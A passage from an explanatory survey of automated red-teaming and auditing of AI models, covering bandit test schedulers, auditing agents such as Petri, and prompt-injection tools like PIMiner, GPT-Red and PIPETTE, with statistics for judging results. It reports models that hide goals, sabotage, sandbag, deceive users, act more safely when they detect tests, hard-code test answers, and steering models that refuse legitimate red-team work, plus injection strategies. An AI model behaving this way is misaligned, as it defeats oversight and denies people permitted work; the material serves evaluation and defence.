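Caching reduces the price of these tokens but not their number. The test summaries and instructions are the same for every request, so the researchers put them at the start of the prompt, where the provider can store and reuse them. About 90% of the ranking prompt came from this cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, 11,900 tokens cost as much as about 2,300 ordinary ones, which is close to the cost of the tests. If cached tokens cost half the normal price, the equivalent is about 6,600. Both estimates treat every token as input, but GPT-4o also writes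 a reason for each of its 30 placements, and caching doesn't reduce the price of that output.

The tester could also spend those tokens on more tests. Without a defence, Thompson sampling used about 960 tokens per attempt, so 11,900 tokens would allow another 12 attempts per request. Under LlamaGuard, each attempt used about 2,600 tokens, so the same budget would allow four or five more. Thompson sampling might do as well as the combination if it had nine or ten attempts instead of five, but the study does not test this.

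A ranking costs much less per run when testers use it for many runs. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, van Deursen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the difficulty of every task in ten test suites for AI agents before running any agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, agents failed a median of 53 of the 100 tasks rated hardest, compared with 27.4 of 100 random tasks. Rating all ten suites cost $45.50 with Claude Sonnet 5, and testers can reuse the ratings for every later agent.

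However, the harder tasks cost more to run, at $80 for the 100 selected tasks and $45 for the random ones. The ranking found 0.66 failures per dollar and random selection found 0.61, so most of the ranking's advantage disappears when money is the limit. A method that grouped tasks by text similarity and took them from each group in turn found 40.7 failures for $57, or 0.71 per dollar, without any judgments from a language model.

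GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might rank adversarial tests better. Asgari and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice of model matters less than expected. When they repeated their ratings with the even weaker GPT-4o mini, for $0.93 in total, the overall pattern was similar. But they were rating the difficulty of tasks, which is different from predicting which test will get past a particular model.

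A tester can also adapt the order to each request without a language model, by using a bandit algorithm that takes text embeddings of the requests as input. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, found that such bandits often matched or beat small language models at choosing among labelled options, at a fraction of the cost. They recommend trying the bandit first unless the task clearly needs judgement about meaning. The scheduling study did not include such a bandit, so it does not show whether matching tests to requests requires a language model.

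### Choosing among test generators

A bandit can also choose between generators instead of finished tests. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten versions of a small language model, each to write tests in a different style, and used a bandit to pick one for each attempt. They tried two rules: UCB, with its bonus for rarely used options, and ε-greedy, which picks the best style so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

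Against GPT-4o, Red-Bandit with UCB succeeded on 29.8% of requests at the first attempt, compared with 48.2% for Atoxia, an earlier method that does not adapt to its target. Within ten attempts, Red-Bandit succeeded on 93.3% and Atoxia on 82.4%. Ziakas and colleagues attribute this to exploration, which reduces early successes but increases later ones. But ten attempts help even a method that learns nothing. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, 97% of requests would succeed at least once in ten attempts.

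In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the bandit improved first-attempt success much less when the generators were trained. With untrained generators, choosing the style by bandit instead of at random raised success from 38.5% to 50.9%. With trained generators, it raised success from 55.8% to 58.7%, a difference of about three requests in a test set of 104.

Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose the target's weaknesses, but the diagnosis often differed between the two selection rules, ε-greedy and UCB. Against GPT-4o, ε-greedy used one style for 46% of its attempts, while UCB used that style for 7%. Because ε-greedy mostly repeats the choice that has worked best so far, it can settle on a style that succeeded early by luck.

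### Choosing among millions of combinations

When the tester builds tests by combining parts from a library, there are too many tests to keep a count for each. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pairs one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics, which gives about 672 million combinations. A small neural network predicts each combination's success from text embeddings, so a result for one combination also changes the predictions for similar ones. In each trial, Thompson sampling scores 500 random combinations and picks one, and a language model turns it into a prompt.

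The baseline picks combinations at random. The table shows the results of 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B. One version of the bandit was set to explore widely, and another to favor combinations that had already worked.

| Who chooses | Successful tests | Different requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 |
| Bandit, exploring widely | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Bandit, pursuing successes | 4,500 | 1,052 |

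The success-seeking bandit had five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more requests. The exploring bandit covered the most requests, with about a third as many successes as the success-seeking one. The exploring bandit is therefore the better choice for a tester who wants to know which harmful requests get through. Steering added little to the running time, because the language models that write, answer and judge the prompts do most of the computing.

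The bandit's training on one model partly carried over to another. Zymet and colleagues trained it against Mistral-7B and then used it on Llama-3-70B without further learning. The exploring version succeeded in 18% of trials, slightly more than the 16% when it learned on Llama-3-70B directly. The success-seeking version fell from 45% to 25%, still well above the 9% for random choice.

Like the STELLAR studies, neither Red-Bandit nor Adaptive Instruction Composition includes a language model making the same choices as a baseline.

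### Running the same test again

AI agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, so a scheduler may also have to decide which tests to run again. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used Thompson sampling to divide a budget of trials among 70 airline customer-service scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury gave each scenario an impact score from 1 (a simple lookup) to 5 (an irreversible action) and multiplied each scenario's random draw by its score. They evaluated the method by replaying 824 recorded trials.

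With 50 trials, Thompson sampling found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a scheduler with perfect foresight could have found, while running the scenarios in turn found 25%. This version of Thompson sampling also used a simple statistical model to predict failures from features such as whether a scenario involves a payment, and gave each prediction the weight of two trials. The predictions helped only with budgets of up to 100 trials. A much simpler ε-greedy rule, which ranks scenarios by impact times observed failure rate, reached 82%.

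These percentages include repeat failures of the same scenario. Judging by the published costs, Thompson sampling found about 44 failures in its 50 trials, which could have come from a few scenarios or from more than 40. Testing the 70 scenarios in turn found about 22 failures, each in a different scenario, because 50 trials were too few to repeat any.

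## Giving an agent the whole search: audits of general-purpose models

Most of the searches described so far started from something a person supplied, such as a list of attributes, a driving grid or a library of attacks. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose chatbot can fail. It might flatter its users, invent sources or damage the code it is supposed to repair. Some faults appear only after several turns of conversation or when the model can operate other software. Some developers therefore give the whole search to an agent, which plans an investigation, talks to the system under test, calls tools, and decides what to try next and when to stop.

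Without a list of the possible tests, a tester can't calculate what share of them the agent has covered. Researchers instead plant flaws in models and count how many the agent finds.

### Three auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three agents that the company also used on its Claude 4 models.

The investigator agent tries to discover a goal that researchers have trained a model to hide. It succeeded in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so either the pooling lost some correct answers or the runs tended to make the same mistakes.

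A black-box tester should expect less than 42%. The investigator agent could search the model's training data and inspect its internal workings, and Anthropic found that both abilities were key to solving the task. The researchers had also developed the agent on the same task they used to test it.

The evaluation agent starts from a description of the behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user, and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Agents seem much better at confirming a suspected flaw than at discovering an unknown one. Girma's agent, similarly, could reliably trigger a robot failure that someone had already specified.

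The red-teaming agent is closest to a black-box search. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, looking for anything of concern, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 40% to 90%. A person also had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, both this agent and the evaluation agent had trouble with subtle flaws, such as a slight tendency to self-promotion, and with flaws that are hard to trigger, such as faking a solution to an impossible programming problem by writing in the expected test answers.

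### How Petri runs an audit

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this kind of audit. A person writes a "seed instruction" in ordinary language, for example to find out whether a model resists being shut down. A language model called the auditor then plans a scenario, plays the user, and invents any tools the system under test can call, along with their results. It responds to each reply and can also return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different continuation. A judge model then scores the finished conversation on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

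The auditor is both search controller and test generator, but only within one seed. Petri runs the seeds in parallel, so a discovery in one conversation does not change what the auditor tries in another. A person steers the search from one seed to the next by reading the results and writing new seeds.

The first published run covered 14 models and 111 seeds. The agent found that several models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. To explain this behaviour, researchers chose features of the scenario to change one at a time. Models reported more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act, when the company's leaders were complicit and when the wrongdoing was more serious.

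### Audits of released models in 2026

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditor models ran every seed once on each system under test, and three judges scored each of the 362 conversations per system. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best overall, while Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users about actions it had taken without being asked. Readers can use the scores to rank models but not to estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use, because the averages depend on how many of the seeds could provoke the behaviour.

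Many capable models can recognise a test and may behave better during one. Petri 2.0 therefore includes a classifier that checks the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite of any that seem unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to make them more plausible. Together, the two measures produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. The classifier alone produced a drop of 37%, and the new seeds alone a drop of 22%.

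However, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative when the tests were more realistic. Based on the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because some opportunities for bad behaviour had become so inconspicuous that the models missed them. If a model passes because it missed an opportunity, the result doesn't show how it would have responded had it noticed.

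Petri has been part of Anthropic's assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute relies on it to evaluate whether models would sabotage AI research. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri's development to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. The company gave neutrality as a reason, since a developer has a conflict of interest when it uses its own tool to audit both its own models and its competitors'. The new version, Petri 3.0, has an add-on that tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. A tester who has no hypotheses can start from the more than 170 built-in seeds listed in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

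### Three saboteurs and a misleading average

A large audit can find a serious flaw and still fail to report it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's usual audit on five models. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were harmless. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

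The researcher classified all five correctly. The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. For the other two, the judge had nearly always flagged the individual conversations that contained sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of results. If 20 of 2,100 conversations showed clear sabotage and scored 1, while the rest averaged 0.2, the overall average would rise only from 0.200 to 0.208. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

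All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more often than released Claude models, which made the averages harder to interpret. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the other hand, the researcher knew to look for sabotage, and none of the sabotaging models had been trained to hide it.

Concealment can defeat an audit even when people run it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify the underperforming models, although it could use the models' internals and further training as well as black-box tests.

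### The same agent with different tools

The software around a language model, often called its harness, determines which tools the model can use and what it sees of the results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving one agent different tools to audit the same models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, making 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviours.

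Claude Haiku 4.5 was the agent in every audit. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing. The table shows the results when it also had one other tool, averaged over 16 runs per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
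|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Other ways of drawing text from the model, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same methods, operated by a helper program | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The second and third rows use the same three methods on the same models. The agent used these methods poorly on its own, and it never called the tool in two thirds of the runs that offered one. The helper program has another language model write a varied set of prompts, sends them all, and returns the prompts with their answers. This raised the success rate by 17 to 23 percentage points without changing the steering model. Part of the gain may come from a larger test budget, because the 25,000-token limit did not include tool output.

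The Petri summaries helped the agent find some behaviours but made it miss others more often. With the summaries, it found that the model deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found the model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Agents that read the summaries sent the model about a third as many probes, and half of these agents used them to test suspicions taken from the summaries. The standard seeds that produced the summaries dealt largely with high-stakes sabotage. A tester could run the two kinds of audit separately and then compare their findings, so that neither narrows the other's search.

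The method researchers used to plant a behaviour mattered even more than the choice of tool. Half of the models had learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and the other half from example conversations. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, the average across tools was 22%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a released model with a flaw that no one planted, so none of these percentages can be used as a detection rate for real audits.

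Repeating an audit helps less than the averages suggest. In one set of models, the agent that could only chat with the model detected its opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. At that rate, ten more runs would have a 48% chance of detecting it. They would also produce 100 guesses, and someone would have to recognise any correct ones.

### How much depends on the steering model

Code agents write and run programs, so a tester can check what they did. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents would carry out 810 risky tasks, such as deleting a sensitive file. Scripts then checked an isolated computer for the damage, so the results didn't rely on a judge's opinion of the agent's reply.

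In RedCodeAgent, a language model decides whether to send a request unchanged or first revise it with one of five tools. It reads an explanation of each failure before trying again, and it stores successful attempts in a memory that it consults on later tasks. The most important comparison is with a sequence of five baselines, which sends the original request, then tries four existing attack methods in a fixed order, stopping at the first success. The table shows results against the code agent OpenCodeInterpreter.

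| Method | Tasks on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original requests only | 55.5% |
| RedCodeAgent steered by Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% |
| RedCodeAgent steered by GPT-4o-mini, without memory | 61.2% |
| Five baselines in sequence | 68.6% |
| RedCodeAgent steered by GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% |
| RedCodeAgent steered by GPT-4o | 74.1% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the agent beat the sequence by four percentage points and averaged 121 seconds per task, against 150 for the sequence. With Llama, it would have lost by more than ten points because 36% of Llama's tool calls failed, mostly due to formatting errors, compared with 0.03% of GPT-4o-mini's. A harness that repaired badly formatted calls might have closed much of the gap, so the result does not show that Llama chose worse attacks. The agent also needed its memory to beat the sequence. The run without memory used a shuffled task order, in which the full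 agent reached 70.3%.

A tester can run both RedCodeAgent and the sequence of baselines, which together would have succeeded on about 79% of the tasks. Guo and colleagues report 82 tasks on which the agent succeeded and every baseline failed. In total, the agent succeeded on about 587 tasks and the sequence on about 556, which implies that the baselines succeeded on about 51 tasks where the agent failed.

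A stronger model is not always better for steering the search, because it may refuse the work. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of the security firm Dreadnode describes models used for steering that mistook a legitimate test for a harmful request and declined to plan it. His team chose Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 for this reason. A tester who sees few failures in a sensitive category should therefore check how many tests the agent ran.

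### Remembering what worked

An agent that starts afresh on every task loses what it learned on the last one. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with PIMiner, which tests for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads, hoping the agent will obey it.

PIMiner keeps three kinds of memory: the history of attempts on the current task, a summary of what has worked on other tasks with the same target, and a library of strategy files written after earlier audits of other models. To keep costs down, a separate language model picks the three most relevant files for each task. After an audit, another model updates the library, recording where a strategy failed as well as where it worked.

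The table gives success rates on a set of tasks called InjecAgent. PAIR, TAP and strategy-based search are earlier methods that start each task from scratch, though the last has a fixed list of strategies. PISmith trains a separate attacking model for every target.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Strategy-based search | PISmith | PIMiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 40% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
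| GPT-4.1-nano | 32% | 54% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 8% | 18% | 100% | 100% |

These gaps may exaggerate the benefit of memory. Wang and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the PISmith paper, so the test budgets and the attacking models may differ. PIMiner used Claude Opus 4.7, a strong model, on only 30 tasks. The three target models are small. On AgentDojo, a harder set of tasks, PIMiner did better than PISmith against one of them and worse against the other two.

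Their own experiments isolate the effect of the memory better. When they removed both the library and the summary but kept the same steering model, the success rate fell by about 20 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another test, PAIR steered by Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on three of 21 tasks (14%), and on 11 (52%) once it could read strategy files from PIMiner's library, with the same attacking model and target.

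The library also lets PIMiner test a new model without further training and with at most ten attempts per task. Building the library cost about $20 in queries to the target models, not counting the steering model, which ran on a Claude subscription. But against Claude Opus 4.5, PIMiner succeeded on only one of 21 tasks in one benchmark and one of 30 in another.

### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, at a scale comparable to some of its largest post-training runs (post-training is the stage after a model's initial training on text). OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for each valid failure it caused, mostly through prompt injection. At the same time, OpenAI trained a varied set of defending models, rewarding them for resisting the attack and completing their original task.

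Training the attacker and defenders together discourages the attacker from repeating itself. In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained a question generator against a chatbot that never changed, so the generator could keep earning rewards for nearly the same question. GPT-Red's defenders learn to resist successful attacks, so those attacks stop earning rewards. An outside tester can't reproduce this effect on a black-box system, because it requires retraining the defenders.

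By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, including GPT-5.5. An early version found a new class of attack that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including changing a price and cancelling a customer's order.

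One experiment compared two steering models against the same coding agent. GPT-Red succeeded on more of the ten data-theft tasks than GPT-5.5 did with suitable instructions, and it used fewer tokens, although the tasks were not part of its training. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that specialised training can help even when the alternative is a strong general model.

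OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against the released version, GPT-5.6 Sol. The training worked against GPT-Red, but an attacker whose attacks weren't used in training could do better. The newly discovered class of attack now succeeds less than 10% of the time, a large improvement but still far above 0.05%. To measure the new model's robustness, a developer would need an attacker that played no part in its training.

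### Comparisons with human testers

On tasks with a fixed goal and a clear test of success, agents now succeed much more often than people. OpenAI tested an agent on a copy of a prompt-injection challenge that human testers had attempted. *GPT-Red* reports that the agent succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. OpenAI does not say how many attempts or how much time each side had per scenario, so the figures don't show which is more efficient.

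PIMiner succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13 of 21 scenarios (62%) from the same challenge, within ten attempts at each. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, its first attempt succeeded in six of the 21 (29%). Wang and colleagues cite an average of 1.0% for human first attempts, but the comparison favours PIMiner because it had already attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in other scenarios from the challenge while building its library.

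People have done better than agents when the task was to work out what was wrong with a model. Three of four human teams uncovered a hidden goal that Anthropic's investigator agent found in only 13% of its runs, or 42% when results were pooled across runs. Four teams are a small sample, and the agent is from 2025. In the test with three saboteurs, the agent produced the evidence, but a person had to interpret it.

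Dheekonda likewise told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform his team's agent at long chains of reasoning, at deception that depends heavily on social context, and at finding weaknesses in new kinds of system. This is his judgement, and Help Net Security also reports that nobody had formally compared the agent with expert testers. Such a comparison would give both the same system, number of queries and working hours, and would count the distinct planted flaws that each correctly identified.

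## Judging the results and what may be claimed from them

Suppose a vendor reports that its testing agent made a camera system fail in 60 of 100 tests, twice as often as an older method, and that the system is weak over mountains in low light. The 60 failures, if real, prove only that the system can fail. The vendor would need separate evidence for each of three further claims: that the agent searches better than the older method, that the system fails often in use, and that mountains and low light cause the failures.

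### A fair comparison

A comparison of two controllers is fair if the rest of the loop is the same for both. They choose from the same test descriptions, the same generator turns those descriptions into inputs, and the same check identifies failures in the responses. Both start from the same results and have the same budget, and repeated and invalid tests count against it.

Methods being compared also need the same rule for counting successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on the chatbot Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient used a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of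 success on each attempt, 392 attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time.

A search that gets many attempts should therefore be compared with a baseline that gets just as many. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each of 160 plain requests 50 times, at a setting that makes responses more random. Llama 2 7B gave at least one response that counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the attacks may have been no better than repeating the plain request.

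Random sampling without repeats is the equivalent baseline for a search through a list. The comparison should also include at least one classical optimiser suited to the tests, such as Bayesian optimisation or evolutionary search.

Using one judge for both methods doesn't guarantee that its errors cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail on half of the tests, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its passes, but catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its passes. The same can happen with two attack methods on one system, for instance if one method's garbled prompts draw confused replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. A person should therefore label a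 sample of responses from each method.

A high success rate is also weak evidence about safety if many of the test requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a set of "harmful" requests in which ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, that seven were borderline, and that two were harmless.

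Running each controller several times with different random seeds shows how much of the difference between them may be luck. Suppose one controller finds an average of 12 failures per run and another finds 9, with a standard deviation of 4 between runs for each. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/3) ≈ 3.3, which is larger than the difference of 3. The tester needs about 15 runs of each controller for that difference to reach two standard errors.

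### What each failure costs

A controller that finds more failures per test may find fewer per dollar. Suppose 2% of the tests that random sampling picks reveal a real failure, and choosing them costs practically nothing. A surrogate raises the rate to 5% and uses 0.1 cents of computing per choice. A language model raises it to 8% and uses 2 cents of tokens per choice. If a test costs c, each choice costs m, and a share r of tests reveal a failure, the average cost of a failure is

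(c + m)/r

| Price of one test | Random sampling | Surrogate | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 cents | **2.5 cents** | 3 cents | 25.6 cents |
| 1 cent | 50 cents | **22 cents** | 37.5 cents |
| 10 cents | $5.00 | $2.02 | **$1.50** |
| $1 | $50.00 | $20.02 | **$12.75** |

Random sampling is cheapest when a test costs less than about 0.07 cents, the surrogate is cheapest between that price and about 3.1 cents, and the language model is cheapest above that. A published comparison that counts only queries to the system under test would favour the language model at every price.

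Each choice also uses more tokens as a search goes on if the language model rereads the whole history each time. This adds to any fixed overhead, such as the ranking prompts in the scheduling study. If each result adds 50 tokens, the model reads about 250,000 tokens of history over 100 tests (50 × 100²/2) and 25 million over 1,000 tests, a hundred times as many for ten times the tests. Summarising the history reduces the total, though a summary may drop a result that later matters.

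When tests are cheap, people's time can cost more than everything else. Suppose a test costs 1 cent and checking one reported failure costs $1. If 90% of the failures reported by random sampling are real, checking adds $1.11 to the cost of each real failure, for a total of $1.61. If the surrogate has drifted towards inputs that the judge wrongly marks as failures, and only 30% of its reports are real, checking adds $3.33, for a total of $3.55. Including the cost of checking therefore changes the surrogate from less than half as expensive as random sampling to more than twice as expensive.

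### Counting distinct failures

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a large number of failures can be less useful than a small one. Two prompt-injection tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that had not been used in the training. On 40 hard tasks, the most successful of these methods hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection 19 times and the other copy 11 times.

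The experiment was repeated with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second way of retraining, in which the model imitates correct actions instead of learning from rewards. The last column of the table is for PIPETTE's own attack tool, which earns an extra reward for new attack strategies.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected, Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
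| Tasks hijacked after learning from rewards (of 40) | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Tasks hijacked after imitation (of 40) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Attacks collected, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after learning from rewards (of 40) | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Tasks hijacked after imitation (of 40) | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only one of the gaps is large. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and if each setup were a coin toss, there would be a 31% chance of PISmith's collection producing the weaker defence in at least three. On Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger, so those setups hardly test the effect of size. The large gap, between 19 and 11, is just under two standard errors, and each figure appears to come from a single retrained model.

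In PIPETTE's results, the largest collection of attacks produced the strongest defence in every setup, so size does no harm in itself. He and colleagues think variety probably explains the difference. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it tends to reuse it across tasks. RL-Hammer has optional rewards for variety, but they compare wording, and its developers reported that it earned them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Zorz (2026) suggests in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a customer who hears that an agent has faced thousands of successful attacks should ask how many were really the same attack.

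He and colleagues count attack strategies instead of wordings. They have a language model explain how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out task details such as names and account numbers. They then convert the explanations into text embeddings and use sparse dictionary learning to look for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce those embeddings. This method describes each explanation as a mixture of only a few strategies, so an attack that combines two of them doesn't count as a new kind. One of the strategies presents the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

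A second language model then rates how completely the known strategies explain a new attack, and the researchers convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. PIPETTE's tool earns extra reward only when an attack succeeds, and earns more when the known strategies explain the attack poorly. The program rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 training steps, so repeating a recent discovery soon stops earning extra reward.

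He et al. used the same rating to check how well each collection covered a family of attacks that none of the tools had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. But nobody has validated the rating against human judgements, and the tools also differed in how many attacks they collected and how they sampled tasks. The researchers therefore don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

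A tester without a training pipeline can borrow the main idea. Someone writes one sentence on how each failure happened, leaving out incidental details, and groups the sentences. A person then checks some pairs from the same group and some from different groups. Reruns can settle doubtful cases. If two failures both disappear when the tester removes the snow from the scene, they probably belong together, however different the pictures look. The report should give the number of groups beside the number of failures, because a search can gain on one measure while losing on the other, as STELLAR-D did.

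The groups can also help estimate how many failure types remain unfound. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a survey of species, in which the number of rare species seen so far helps estimate how many remain unseen. Suppose 500 random tests reveal nine failure types, four seen once and two seen twice. One standard estimator, Good–Turing, puts the chance that the next test reveals a new type at about 4/500, or 0.8%. Another, Chao1, which usually underestimates, puts the total number of types at 9 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 13. Both assume that each type's chance of turning up stays the same, which is false for a search that learns from its results.

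### Why a steered search gives no failure rate

The PIPETTE study deliberately used 40 hard tasks where at least one simple attack had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Across all 420 available tasks, each simple attack succeeded between 25% and 46% of the time. The researchers used the smaller set because an adaptive attack makes around 250 attempts on each task, so running two such attacks on all 420 would have taken up to 209,160 runs per defended model. They call their result a stress test and warn readers not to treat it as an estimate of the overall rate.

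Every steered search selects tests in this way, though less openly. The failure rate in use is

R = Σ p(w)f(w)

where p(w) is how often situation w occurs in real use and f(w) is the probability that the system fails in it. A steered search replaces p(w) with its own preferences, so the share of its tests that fail depends on the controller as much as on the system.

Weighting can undo the selection if the tester knows the probability gₜ(w) with which the controller would choose each test at step t. If yₜ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate after n tests is

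R̂ = (1/n) Σ yₜ p(wₜ)/gₜ(wₜ)

Suppose fog makes up 2% of real use, but the controller picks a foggy scene 80% of the time, and a program draws the details of each scene at random. If 40 of 80 foggy tests and one of 20 clear tests fail, the raw failure rate is 41%. Each foggy failure is weighted by 0.02/0.80 = 0.025 and the clear one by 0.98/0.20 = 4.9, so the estimate is (40 × 0.025 + 4.9)/100 = 5.9%. Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is very uncertain. If the clear test that failed had passed, the estimate would have been 1%.

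The calculation is rarely possible when a language model chooses the tests, because the model doesn't output the probability of each choice. Some scenes may also have no chance of being chosen, and no weighting can recover information about them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same problem in conventional software testing, where tests stop being independent once the generator learns from feedback. It suggests adapting the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which ecologists use to correct surveys that concentrate on places where they have already found animals. That estimator also requires the probability of each observation.

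A simpler solution is to use part of the testing budget for random draws from the operating distribution and estimate the failure rate from those alone. The steered tests then provide failures to fix. If nobody knows the operating distribution, such as when the product has no users yet, the tester can report failure rates for separate conditions, such as fog and clear weather, and leave others to combine them.

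### Zero failures in n tests

When a random sample reveals no failures, a simple rule limits how high the failure rate can be. If the rate is R, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − R)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives R ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 300 random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If the failure check catches only 90% of failures, the upper bound after n tests rises from about 3/n to about 3.3/n, because the check may have missed some.

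The rule does not apply to tests that a controller chose, because it depends on every test having the same chance R of failing. Suppose a language model predicts that fog will cause failures and runs 300 foggy tests, all of which pass. If the system fails in 10% of clear midday scenes, and these make up half of real use, its failure rate is at least 5%, but the rule would put it below 1%.

Passing 300 tests chosen to make the system fail is stronger evidence than passing 300 random ones, provided each chosen test was at least as likely to fail as a random one. A search that found no failures provides no evidence that this condition holds. Checking whether the search finds planted faults can provide some, though success on those may not carry over to real faults. The rule also does not hold when the random tests are nearly identical, since 300 rewordings of one question are closer to a single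 test than to 300.

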